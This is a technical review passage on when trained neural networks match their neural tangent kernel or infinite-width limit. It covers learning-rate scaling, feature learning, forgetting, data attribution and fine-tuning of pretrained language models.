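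For the averaged convolutional network, ensembling widens the network's lead over the kernel from 4 points to 8. Randomness can't explain this lead, and neither can a large learning rate, because these networks were trained below the threshold. The kernel also had an advantage in the comparison, since Lee and colleagues tuned its regularisation on held-out images but did not regularise the basic networks. At 512 channels, this network is not close to its infinite-width limit.

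The linearised copy of the same network had not fitted its training images after more than 10 million steps. Averaging over the image makes the kernel's eigenvalues far more unequal, which slows linearised training by a factor of about 1,000. The copy's 70% accuracy therefore comes from incomplete training, while the NTK's 77% comes from solving the equations directly.

Preprocessing can also hide a difference between models. Whitening the images, which removes much of the correlation between pixels, raised the averaged network's accuracy to 84% and its NTK's to 83%, shrinking the gap from almost 4 points to half a point. But whitening does not make a network wider, and the two models may still make different mistakes.

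### Learning rate, weight decay and width

In the NTK parameterisation, raising the learning rate above the threshold added about 2 points for the fully connected and averaged networks and had little effect on the flattened network. In the standard parameterisation, the flattened network gained about 5 points.

Lee and colleagues found that weight decay changed the flattened network most when combined with early stopping. In the NTK parameterisation, weight decay alone left the network's accuracy at 61%, but the two together raised it to 76%, 9 points above the NTK. Regularising the kernel is not equivalent to weight decay, because kernel regularisation penalises distance from the initial weights.

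Accuracy usually rose with width, but the flattened network in the NTK parameterisation did best at an intermediate width, even though it had enough weights to fit the training data at every width tested. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is related to how convolutional layers respond to shifted images. When an image moves sideways, the features move with it, and a narrow network can use this regularity. The regularity has no effect on the output in the infinite-width limit of the flattened design.

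One experiment tested this idea by shifting the test images. The accuracy of a wide flattened network fell as quickly as that of a fully connected network, while a narrower flattened network with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. This result is better evidence for the kernel theory than matching accuracies would be, because it tests a specific prediction about which mistakes a wide network makes.

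### How error falls with more data

A comparison at one dataset size can be misleading, because the more accurate model may change as the dataset grows. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how quickly test error falls with the number of training images m. They fitted the curve

error = A(1/m + a)^β

where a allows the error to level off and a larger β means that it falls faster. While a is negligible, ten times as much data halves the error if β is 0.30 but reduces it by only 37% if β is 0.20.

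They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They trained the network, the NTK and the linearised copy (without its initial output) with squared loss, the same momentum and the same learning rate. The learning rate was low enough for the linear models to converge. The network used the NTK parameterisation, so all three models would coincide at infinite width. Width means the number of channels in the first layers, and later layers have up to eight times as many.

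| Model | Width | Learning rate relative to the main experiment | Exponent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 64 | 1 | 0.307 |
| Network | 16 | 1 | 0.276 |
| Network | 1,024 | 1 | 0.279 |
| Network | 64 | 3 | 0.333 |
| Network | 64 | 1/10 | 0.262 |
| Network | 64 | 1/1,000 | 0.204 |
| NTK | Infinite | 1 | 0.213 |
| Linearised copy | 64 | 1 | 0.185 |

In the main experiment, the network's error fell from 15.0% with 500 images to 4.1% with 64,000. A second task, deciding whether photographed house numbers were odd or even, gave similar exponents of 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the NTK and 0.19 for the linearised copy.

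Increasing the width from 16 to 1,024 hardly changed the exponent. But with the training set fixed at 4,000 images, the network's error first fell as the width increased, then rose towards the NTK's. The linearised copy's error approached the same value from above. On the house numbers, with only 1,000 images and widths up to 4,096, the network's error rose more at large widths. The theory predicts these trends, but they also show that very wide networks can still be noticeably more accurate than their infinite-width limit.

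The learning rate had a much larger effect. At a thousandth of the original rate, the exponent fell to 0.204, close to the NTK's 0.213. Most of the network's advantage in exponent at width 64 therefore depended on its learning rate, even though that rate was below the threshold for a catapult. Vyas and colleagues did not have the compute to repeat this test at other widths. On a smaller artificial task, where they could lower the rate until the error stopped changing, the network still did better than both linear models. A high learning rate increases a finite network's advantage but may not be the only cause of it.

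More data can also improve the network's own tangent kernel, whereas the NTK is fixed before training. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on up to about a million images, extracted each final kernel and used it to learn from only 500 images. The more images a network had been trained on, the better its kernel performed. A kernel taken from a network trained on 16,000 or 64,000 images was better than the initial one, but its error fell more slowly with further data than the network's did.

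### A strict condition for fast optimisation

Another test leaves accuracy aside and measures how much the gradients change. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, started from a theorem about natural gradient descent, which rescales each step so that all components of the error shrink at similar speeds. Zhang, Martens and Grosse had proved in 2019 that it converges fast if the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue λ_min is positive at initialisation and the Jacobian J is stable. The Jacobian is the matrix of output gradients, with one row per training example. Stability means that some C of at most ½ satisfies

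‖J_θ − J_θ₀‖ ≤ (C/3)√λ_min

for every θ within a distance of

ρ = 3‖y − f₀‖/√λ_min

of the initial weights. A network that is exactly linear in its weights has C = 0.

Wenger and colleagues drew random points at distance ρ from θ₀ and calculated the C that each would require. A single value above ½ is enough to violate the condition. They first tested a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 16 training examples, the case that should suit the theory best. The smallest eigenvalue was clearly positive from a width of about 500, but the required C was still above ½ at a width of 10 million. In the theory for this network, the bound on the Jacobian's change shrinks only as n^(−1/6) with width n, so halving it takes a network 64 times as wide.

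Deeper networks on the same data also failed. For a wide residual network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images, C was many orders of magnitude too large, and adding images increased it further.

Natural gradient descent could still converge quickly despite these failures, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The failures also don't measure the linearised model's error. The earlier formula for the distance the linearised model travels puts its endpoint at most ‖y − f₀‖/√λ_min from θ₀, which is a third of ρ. The random points are therefore at least three times as far from θ₀ as that endpoint, and usually in directions that training would not take.

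The condition is also very strict when the eigenvalues are unequal. If they range from 0.01 to 100, the initial Jacobian has a norm of 10, but the condition allows it to change by at most about 0.017, or less than 0.2%. A network could exceed this limit and still follow its linearised model closely on the parts of the target that matter most.

### Uncertainty and exploration

Kernel theory also gives formulas for how uncertain a network's predictions are. Wenger and colleagues show an example in which the predictions and uncertainties of a network with layers of 128 units are very different from those of its infinite-width limit. Making the network about ten times as wide did not bring the two much closer.

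They then tested a use of uncertainty in bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward for that action only. One common rule is to choose the action with the highest value of

predicted reward + γ × uncertainty

so that the algorithm sometimes tries actions it knows little about. If γ is too large, it keeps exploring and rarely uses what it has learned. NeuralUCB, an algorithm published in 2020, has a near-optimal performance guarantee when kernel theory sets γ.

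Wenger and colleagues tried this on standard benchmarks with networks of widths 100 and 1,024. The theoretical γ quickly became so large that the algorithm did almost nothing but explore, and it often performed no better than random choice. The wider network made no visible difference. A constant γ of 0.01 worked best, but they had to search over several values to find it. They did almost as well without such a search by choosing the scale of the uncertainty according to how well the resulting model explained the observed rewards.

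The successful versions also calculated uncertainty from a tangent kernel, taken from the finite network at its trained weights. The experiment is therefore more a test of the theoretical γ, which comes from a loose worst-case bound, than of gradient-based uncertainty estimates. The infinite-width formulas can be accurate when training keeps a network in the kernel regime, as in Plenk and colleagues' comparison with an ensemble.

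### Forgetting earlier tasks

A network that learns several tasks in turn often loses accuracy on the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In the kernel regime, one can calculate this forgetting in advance because the kernel between old and new images stays fixed. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in 2022 that wider networks forget less, and lazy training was a possible explanation.

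Wenger and colleagues confirmed the trend for networks with one hidden layer on rotated handwritten digits. As width grew, forgetting decreased and the relative distance from initialisation approached zero. In wide residual networks on harder image tasks, forgetting decreased with width only when training on each task was short. This was mainly because these networks had learned less and so had less to forget. When training on each task continued until accuracy was high, widening no longer reduced forgetting, and the weights moved a large relative distance at every width.

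Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, resolved much of the apparent conflict by changing the parameterisation. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 divided into a sequence of tasks, and measured forgetting as a share of the accuracy first learned, so that networks that had learned little would not seem to forget less. Wider networks forgot less in the NTK parameterisation but not in μP, where features keep changing at every width. When they repeated Wenger and colleagues' experiment, longer training and larger learning rates changed the tangent kernel more. On this evidence, width reduces forgetting only when it also reduces feature learning.

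Graldi and colleagues varied a constant γ₀ that moves a network from the kernel regime, near zero, to full feature learning, at one. Accuracy over the whole sequence of tasks was highest at about 0.1, so a little feature learning was better than none. The best value was about the same at different widths, and forgetting rose sharply above it. When the networks trained on all the classes at once, more feature learning always helped.

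### A simplified attention model

Transformers rely on attention, a mechanism that combines pieces of the input according to how relevant they are to one another. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, studied a simplified version. They put all the training images into a matrix X, with one image per row, and replaced it with

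XXᵀX

This turns each image into a weighted sum of all the training images, where more similar images get larger weights. After rescaling every row to the same length, they trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on the result. They compared its outputs with those of the NTK for the same architecture, and did the same for a ReLU network trained on the original images. The table gives the distance between the outputs:

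| Images | Model | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU network | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST | With simplified attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU network | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | With simplified attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

The ReLU network came closer to its kernel predictor as it widened, though only by 13% on MNIST. The attention model moved further away as it widened on CIFAR-10, but at width 4,096 its distance was still less than a quarter of the ReLU network's. On MNIST, the attention model's distance rose and fell across the full range of widths.

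Minoza and colleagues did not train their networks as NTK theory assumes. They used Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 and started with weights of typical size 0.01, so a single early step could move a weight by a tenth of its initial size at any width. For ten classes they trained with cross-entropy, while the kernel predictor minimises squared error. The two architectures behaved differently under the same training, but the experiment doesn't show what attention would do at the learning rates the theory prescribes.

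### Do the enormous widths follow from the proof?

Minoza and colleagues state that the attention model needs a width above 10²⁴ on MNIST and 10²⁹ on CIFAR-10 to reach the kernel regime. Their argument starts with the matrix of inner products between training images. Let λ₁ and λ_r be its largest and smallest positive eigenvalues, and κ their ratio, which they measure as about 1,200 for MNIST. The attention step cubes every eigenvalue, so the ratio becomes κ³, or about 1.7 billion. For a network of width n and m training examples, they prove that with high probability the error in the initial kernel is at most a constant times

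λ₁³ √(m log m / n)

They then require this bound to be at most a fraction ε of the kernel's smallest relevant eigenvalue, which they estimate as at least λ_r³/2. Apart from a constant factor, that gives

n ≥ 4κ⁶ m log m / ε²

For MNIST, κ⁶ is about 3 × 10¹⁸ and m log m is about 660,000, which gives the figure of 10²⁴ before dividing by ε².

Like the convergence proofs described earlier, this argument shows only that such a width is sufficient. To prove that narrower networks fail, Minoza and colleagues would need a lower bound on the error, which their proof does not include. By one of their estimates, the ordinary ReLU network needs a width of order κ²m log m, or about 10¹² on MNIST, but they interpret the decrease in its distance at widths up to 4,096 as a sign of convergence.

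In another of the paper's measurements, which compared only the relative sizes of the kernel's entries, the attention model's initial kernel became more like its infinite-width limit as the network widened. The title's claim that no practical width is enough therefore does not follow from the theorem.

The model is also very different from a transformer. Attention in a transformer combines the tokens within one input, using trained weights to determine their relevance and a softmax to normalise the results, and many layers repeat the process. In the simplified model, attention mixes different training images, has no trainable weights and runs once before training. The rest of the model is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and unusual inputs. When Minoza and colleagues added a softmax to their design, all the images ended up with nearly the same features, so that version provides little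 evidence about transformers either.

### Consequences for data attribution

Attribution methods that rely on a linearised model hold the kernel fixed, but removing training examples can also change a real network's kernel. Vyas and colleagues found that trained kernels kept improving with more data, which shows that this effect can be substantial when the training set changes a lot.

Minoza and colleagues argue that attribution scores for transformers are therefore unreliable. They altered training images slightly to mislead the model and measured what share of the most helpful examples became harmful. On ten-class MNIST, 28.9% switched in the attention model and 3.3% in the ReLU network under one standard attack. On two-class CIFAR-10, the rates were similar, at 14.0% and 15.5%. These rates measure how sensitive the scores are to altered images, but checking whether the scores correctly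 predict the effect of removing an example requires retraining.

Some attribution methods can work even where the infinite-width kernel fails, because they depend on a different kind of linearity. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes a method that gives each training example a weight and calculates how the trained model's output changes as those weights change. The method takes the derivative through the whole of training, including all the changes in the network's features. The approximation is linear in the weights of the examples, not in the weights of the network, so it can be accurate for small changes to the data even if the network has left the kernel regime. This accuracy requires training to respond smoothly to such changes, which depends on the training settings.

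Influence functions, an older method that needs less computation, use the gradients and curvature at the trained weights to estimate the effect of removing a training example. Their usual derivation assumes a convex loss, but Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, derived them without that assumption, as a limit of differentiating through training. They also stress that the same dataset can produce different models, because the initial weights and batch order are random. Removing an example may therefore change the spread of possible outputs without changing their average.

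*Under the Influence* (2026) warns that neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind influence functions. Influence scores are sensitive to the randomness of retraining and can miss the combined effect of a group of examples. The most direct check is to remove examples, retrain and compare the result with the prediction. Depending on which effect the method is meant to estimate, this check can use the same initial weights and batch order or average over many runs.

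## Training at large width as it is done in practice

Developers train most large models in the standard parameterisation. The learning rates they find by tuning often fall only as about 1/√n, where n is the network's width, and the models do learn features. The usual theory doesn't account for this. With a rate of 1/n, the features change less and less during training as n grows, and with any larger rate, the theory predicts that the outputs grow without bound. Haas and colleagues trace the contradiction to the loss function. Under cross-entropy, training remains stable even though the logits grow without bound as the width increases.

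### One step at a large learning rate

Let h be the vector of n activations in the last hidden layer, each of order one, and let V be the output weights. Let χ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. One step of SGD on a single example changes V by −ηχhᵀ, which changes the logits on that example by

ΔV h = −ηχ(h · h) ≈ −ηnχ

This change is of order one at a rate of 1/n. At a rate of 1/√n, it is of order √n, or about 100 for a network of width 10,000.

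The next step depends on the loss. For squared loss, χ is the error f − y, which is now about 100 times larger. Even if the hidden layers stay fixed, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 100 = −99, so an error of 1 grows to almost a million in three steps. For cross-entropy, χ is softmax(f) − y, and its entries stay between −1 and 1 however large the logits become. An update to the output weights can therefore change a logit by at most about 100. A very wide network memorises an example in a single step, after which the correct logit is far above the others, χ is almost zero, and the example has almost no further effect.

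The hidden layers benefit from the larger rate. As in the earlier example with two hidden layers, a step on the matrix between them changes the next layer's activations by about η√n. The first layer has a fixed number of inputs, so its activations change by only about η/√n. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, this gives the following changes per step:

| Learning rate | Logits | Later hidden layers | First hidden layer |
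|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n = 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| n^(−3/4) = 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 1/√n = 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |

When the learning rate scales as 1/√n with width n, the later hidden layers keep learning features at every width, while the first layer's learning shrinks to zero as width grows. If the learning rate shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, a step changes the output weights by more than their initial size. This increases the gradients reaching the hidden layers and, in turn, the activations, so training diverges under cross-entropy too.

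Haas and colleagues call the range of learning rates between 1/n and 1/√n "controlled divergence". They prove that the loss, gradients and activations stay bounded in this range under cross-entropy as the width n grows. They also prove that any rate above order 1/n is unstable under squared loss. The theorem covers networks with at least two hidden layers, trained by SGD on one example at a time for a fixed number of steps. They give only a heuristic argument for rates above 1/√n under cross-entropy.

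A network trained at 1/√n does not approach its linearised model as its width grows. The linearised model holds the gradient of the output fixed, but the part of that gradient with respect to V is the activations h. If h changes by order one at every width, so does that part of the gradient.

### Tests on image classifiers and language models

Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks of widths up to 16,384 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, mostly for a single pass through the data. In deep networks of width n, the largest stable learning rate under SGD fell roughly as 1/√n with cross-entropy and as 1/n with squared loss. The best learning rate was usually close to the largest stable one. Networks with one hidden layer have no matrix between wide layers that could diverge, and their largest stable learning rate under cross-entropy hardly fell with width, as the theory predicts.

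They also measured the effect of each layer's weight changes separately, in a network with two hidden layers of width n, trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate proportional to 1/√n. As n grew, the first layer's effect fell as 1/n, the second layer's stayed constant, and the logits grew as √n. These trends were already clear at a width of about 512.

If bounded gradients explain the success of cross-entropy, the choice of loss should matter less in μP, where the logits do not grow with width. In eight-layer networks, the gap in training accuracy between the two losses was much smaller in μP than in the standard parameterisation.

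The language models were GPT-style transformers with six blocks and widths from 256 to 4,096, which gave them 30 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each trained on about 1.4 billion tokens. With SGD, the best learning rate and the largest stable one both fell again as about 1/√n.

Adam needs a separate calculation because each step changes a weight by about η. In a hidden matrix, n aligned changes of this size add up to ηn, so a learning rate of 1/n is enough for feature learning. At that rate the logits still grow with width, because the changes in the last hidden layer align with the initial output weights and contribute n × 1 × 1/√n = √n. To keep the logits bounded, the rate would have to fall as n^(−3/2), and the change in the features would then shrink to zero as width grows.

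In deep fully connected networks, the best learning rate for Adam typically fell roughly as 1/n. In the language models it fell only as about 1/√n, but when Haas and colleagues froze the trainable parameters of the normalisation layers, the trend moved towards 1/n. A normalisation layer rescales the activations and then multiplies each one by its own trainable weight. The effects of these weights do not add up over n terms, so the weights, like those in the first layer, need a larger learning rate to have any effect. Normalisation also limits the damage from activations that grow too large.

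This account of Adam in transformers is less well supported than the one for SGD, because a learning rate of 1/√n is above the stable range that the analysis gives for fully connected networks under Adam, and each Adam result for the language models comes from one run.

Infinite-width theory predicts that, at a learning rate that does not change with the width n, updates to the second hidden layer grow in proportion to n. In another experiment, Haas and colleagues measured growth closer to √n, even at the largest widths they tested. The predicted growth appeared when they set the initial output weights to zero, so those weights had evidently been hiding it. By extrapolation, a network with ordinary initial output weights would start to follow the prediction at a width of about 40 million.

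### Catapults and weak alignment as explanations

Haas and colleagues tested whether recovery from an early catapult could also explain why large rates are stable. In a two-layer linear network with squared loss and the standard parameterisation, the largest workable rate still fell as 1/n, both in their analysis and in simulations run to convergence. A catapult can raise the limit by a constant factor, but here it did not change how the limit depends on width.

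Everett and colleagues had proposed a different explanation in 2024. The usual scaling rules assume that weight updates stay aligned with the activations they multiply, so that n small effects add up. If that alignment disappeared during training, the effects would mostly cancel, and the hidden and output layers could use learning rates √n times larger. For Adam in the standard parameterisation, the learning rate would then scale as 1/√n instead of 1/n, which would account for the gap.

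Everett and colleagues measured alignment in transformers with eight blocks, at three model sizes. Their score is 0.5 when a layer's weights and inputs are unrelated and 1 when they are fully aligned. With Adam, the scores started at 0.5, varied a good deal during training, and stayed at or below 0.8 in the feed-forward layers. In the standard parameterisation, the output layer's score peaked between 0.7 and 0.8. They concluded that the usual theory may be too conservative.

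However, this score combines the initial weights with the updates, and the initial weights are much larger. Suppose a hidden layer of width 10,000 has initial weights of size 0.01 and fully aligned updates of size 0.0001. The updates change the layer's output by as much as its initial size, yet the combined score is only about 0.54. Haas and colleagues therefore measured the updates separately. The updates' alignment with the activations weakened during training, but by a similar amount at every width, even after about 2,000 batches. If alignment halves at every width, the best learning rate changes by the same factor at every width, so the weakening does not explain the 1/√n trend.

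The learning rates that Everett and colleagues found by tuning are also evidence of strong alignment. They scaled each layer type's rate as a power of the width n, with exponents derived by assuming either full alignment or no alignment, and tuned a common multiplier at each of fourteen widths from 128 to 16,384. If the exponents are right, the best multiplier should not depend on width. Under Adam, with the full-alignment exponents, it was nearly constant in the standard parameterisation, falling as n^(−0.05). With the no-alignment exponents, it fell as n^(−0.58) to n^(−0.69) in the standard, NTK and μP parameterisations. Tuning therefore cancelled the extra factor of √n that assuming no alignment adds to the rates, and reduced them slightly further.

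The final losses do not distinguish between the two assumptions. The table gives the lowest losses reached with Adam for models of 26.8 billion parameters. The runs in the last two columns also used constants for each type of layer, tuned at a smaller width.

| Parameterisation | One rate for all layers | Layer rates, full alignment | Layer rates, no alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.625 | 2.572 | 2.575 |
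| NTK | 2.592 | 2.591 | 2.581 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.599 | 2.590 |

With suitable learning rates, the three parameterisations perform almost equally well. The NTK parameterisation leads to the kernel regime only with the learning rates of the kernel theory, which none of these models used. Everett and colleagues recommend the standard parameterisation with Adam, using a learning rate that does not depend on the width n for the embedding layer (the transformer's first layer) and one that scales as 1/n for the other layers. With those rates, a model with 15.3 billion parameters in the standard parameterisation did better than a μP model with 26.8 billion.

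The two groups still disagree about the output layer. Everett and colleagues assume that its initial weights do not line up with changes in the last hidden layer. If so, standard networks could learn features without their logits growing. Haas and colleagues measured this alignment and found that it persists as networks widen.

The number of outputs may explain why the growth is hard to see in language models. In the standard parameterisation at width n, an initial output matrix with k outputs can amplify a change in the hidden activations by a factor of at most about 1 + √(n/k). Between widths 128 and 16,384, this bound rises only from 1.05 to 1.6 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but from 4.6 to 41 for ten image classes. Consistent with this, Haas and colleagues found that the recommended rates did not carry over from narrow to wide networks on image data, where the best multiplier kept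 falling as the width grew.

### A wide limit that is not linear

The infinite-width limit of a feature-learning network can describe real networks, even though a linear model cannot. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained μP networks of many widths on the same data. The tasks used small images, ImageNet and text, and were about as difficult as those practitioners face.

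Most of the runs trained online, without repeating data. Early in training, sufficiently wide networks had almost identical losses and gave nearly the same logits on individual test inputs. Their internal features and attention patterns also matched.

The width needed for this agreement depended on the task:

| Task | Approximate width needed | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million small synthetic images | 128 | One pass |
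| ImageNet | 512 | Four passes, with altered copies of the images |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | 4,000 | One pass |

On the harder tasks, narrower networks eventually did worse than wider ones, and the narrowest did so first. Widening a network therefore lengthens the part of training that the infinite-width limit can describe.

The networks agree across widths even though their features change during training. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-5m, the inputs to the units of the last block had a Gaussian distribution before training. Training changed this distribution a lot, but the new distribution was nearly the same at every width. The two-layer linear network behaves similarly in μP, where Haas and colleagues find that width affects only the random starting values.

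Vyas and colleagues could not train an infinitely wide network, so they used their widest one in its place. Agreement between large widths is good evidence that the networks are converging as width grows, but it does not rule out a slow trend beyond the largest width. They did not find the same agreement in the NTK parameterisation.

They also tested whether the narrow networks fell behind because of their random initial weights. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes most of this randomness. It lowered the loss, but a single wide network still did better. On the harder tasks, most of the shortfall was a systematic effect of width. For the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 described earlier, by contrast, averaging 64 networks was enough to match the accuracy of the NTK.

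Repeating the data weakened the agreement between widths. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes on 200,000 images, the training losses approached zero but still differed between widths, even among the widest networks. Performance on test images still converged across widths.

### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a new task. A model can be linearised around its pretrained weights just as around random ones, and the linearised model has an empirical tangent kernel. The NTK itself does not apply, because it describes networks with random initial weights.

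Pretraining can make a model nearly linear on a new task by leaving it little to learn. In the earlier example with a single weight, the linearised model was off by 25% when training had to raise the output by 1. If pretraining has already brought the output close to its target, so that it has to rise by only 0.1, the error is 2.5%. The curvature is the same in both cases, so this mechanism differs from widening a network.

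Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a theorem about width and pretraining. They call a task natural if wider pretrained models come closer to solving it before any fine-tuning, so that χ tends to zero on every example as the width grows. They prove that fine-tuning on such a task approaches the kernel regime, provided that the outputs stay bounded as the model widens and that fine-tuning can still change them. Width helps partly because the definition of a natural task assumes that wider pretrained models are better at it.

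A prompt can make a task natural by turning it into one that the model practised in pretraining. To classify a film review, for example, one can add "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". Malladi and colleagues tested 14 language tasks in this way on RoBERTa-base, a masked language model, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. These are some of the test accuracies for SGD with 64 examples:

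| Task | Fine-tuned model | Empirical kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Customer reviews, positive or negative (CR) | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Types of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. Similar accuracy does not establish linearity, so Malladi and colleagues also linearised the fine-tuned models and measured how much their kernels had changed. Eight tasks consistently passed all the tests, but the thresholds were generous. The linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's average relative change had to be below 2, which would allow every entry to double. The results support a rough linear description of these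 eight tasks, but do not show the close agreement in outputs that Lee and colleagues found at small learning rates.

Pretraining explains the differences between tasks better than width does, because the model and its width were the same throughout. On tasks where the kernel was within 3 points of fine-tuning with a prompt, the gap grew to as much as 16 points when a new output layer replaced the prompt. The tasks where the kernel failed tended to have unnatural prompts, such as the one for classifying question types, which was little more than a colon. Width may still contribute to the linearity that all the tasks share, but an experiment on one model cannot measure that. The small training sets probably helped too, as they did for networks trained from random weights.

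The learning rate also affected whether fine-tuning stayed in the kernel regime. The kernel did well at classifying news topics, but fine-tuning with Adam at the best learning rate did not stay in that regime. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small rate could have solved the task linearly, but tuning selected a larger one.

### Low-rank adapters and recent tests

Developers often fine-tune large models with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze each weight matrix W and train a small addition to it:

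W + BA

B has only r columns and A only r rows, where the rank r is much smaller than the size of W. One factor starts random and the other at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. If A starts at zero, its gradient is the gradient for W multiplied by the random matrix Bᵀ. Such random projections roughly preserve inner products, and Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that the adapter's kernel is close to that of full fine-tuning when r is large enough.

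The requirement that the rank be "large enough" matters at the ranks people use. In the worst case, a single layer's contribution to the kernel at one input has a relative standard deviation of √(2/r), which is 35% at rank 16, although errors in different layers partly cancel. The theorem shows that if full fine-tuning by SGD is in the kernel regime, fine-tuning with adapters is too, with nearly the same kernel, but it does not show that adapters make fine-tuning linear.

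Recent work on larger models often assumes the kernel regime on weaker evidence. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, use a kernel analysis to choose which tokens should contribute gradients during fine-tuning. To justify the analysis, they report that mean weight drift stayed below 0.011 in every parameter group of LLaMA-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Drift measures how far the weights moved, which does not establish linearity. Even if 0.011 means a relative change of 1.1%, changes of that size in a layer with 4,096 inputs could alter its outputs by about 70% of their typical size if they lined up with the activations.

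Kowsher and Chen's method matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning in nearly all their tests while using less memory. A model that is far from linear could also produce this result, and they describe the kernel analysis as a guide to design and not an exact description of training.

A more direct approach is to force the model to stay near its pretrained weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add the penalty ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² to a squared loss, where θ₀ now stands for the pretrained weights. If the gradient of the outputs has length at most G near θ₀, they show that the distance moved by time t is at most

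2G‖f₀ − y‖ (1 − e^(−βt))/β

With the penalty, this bound levels off at 2G‖f₀ − y‖/β instead of growing in proportion to t. The formula does not include width. Doubling β halves this limit on the distance, and good pretraining lowers it by reducing the initial error.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also bound the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearised copy. That bound keeps growing with training time, even for an exactly linear model, so it is too loose to show that the two stay close over a long run. Plenk and colleagues' guarantee for the same kind of penalty holds at all times, but it requires a very wide network with random initial weights. A stronger penalty may also prevent the model from learning the new task well, because it keeps the weights very close to their pretrained values.
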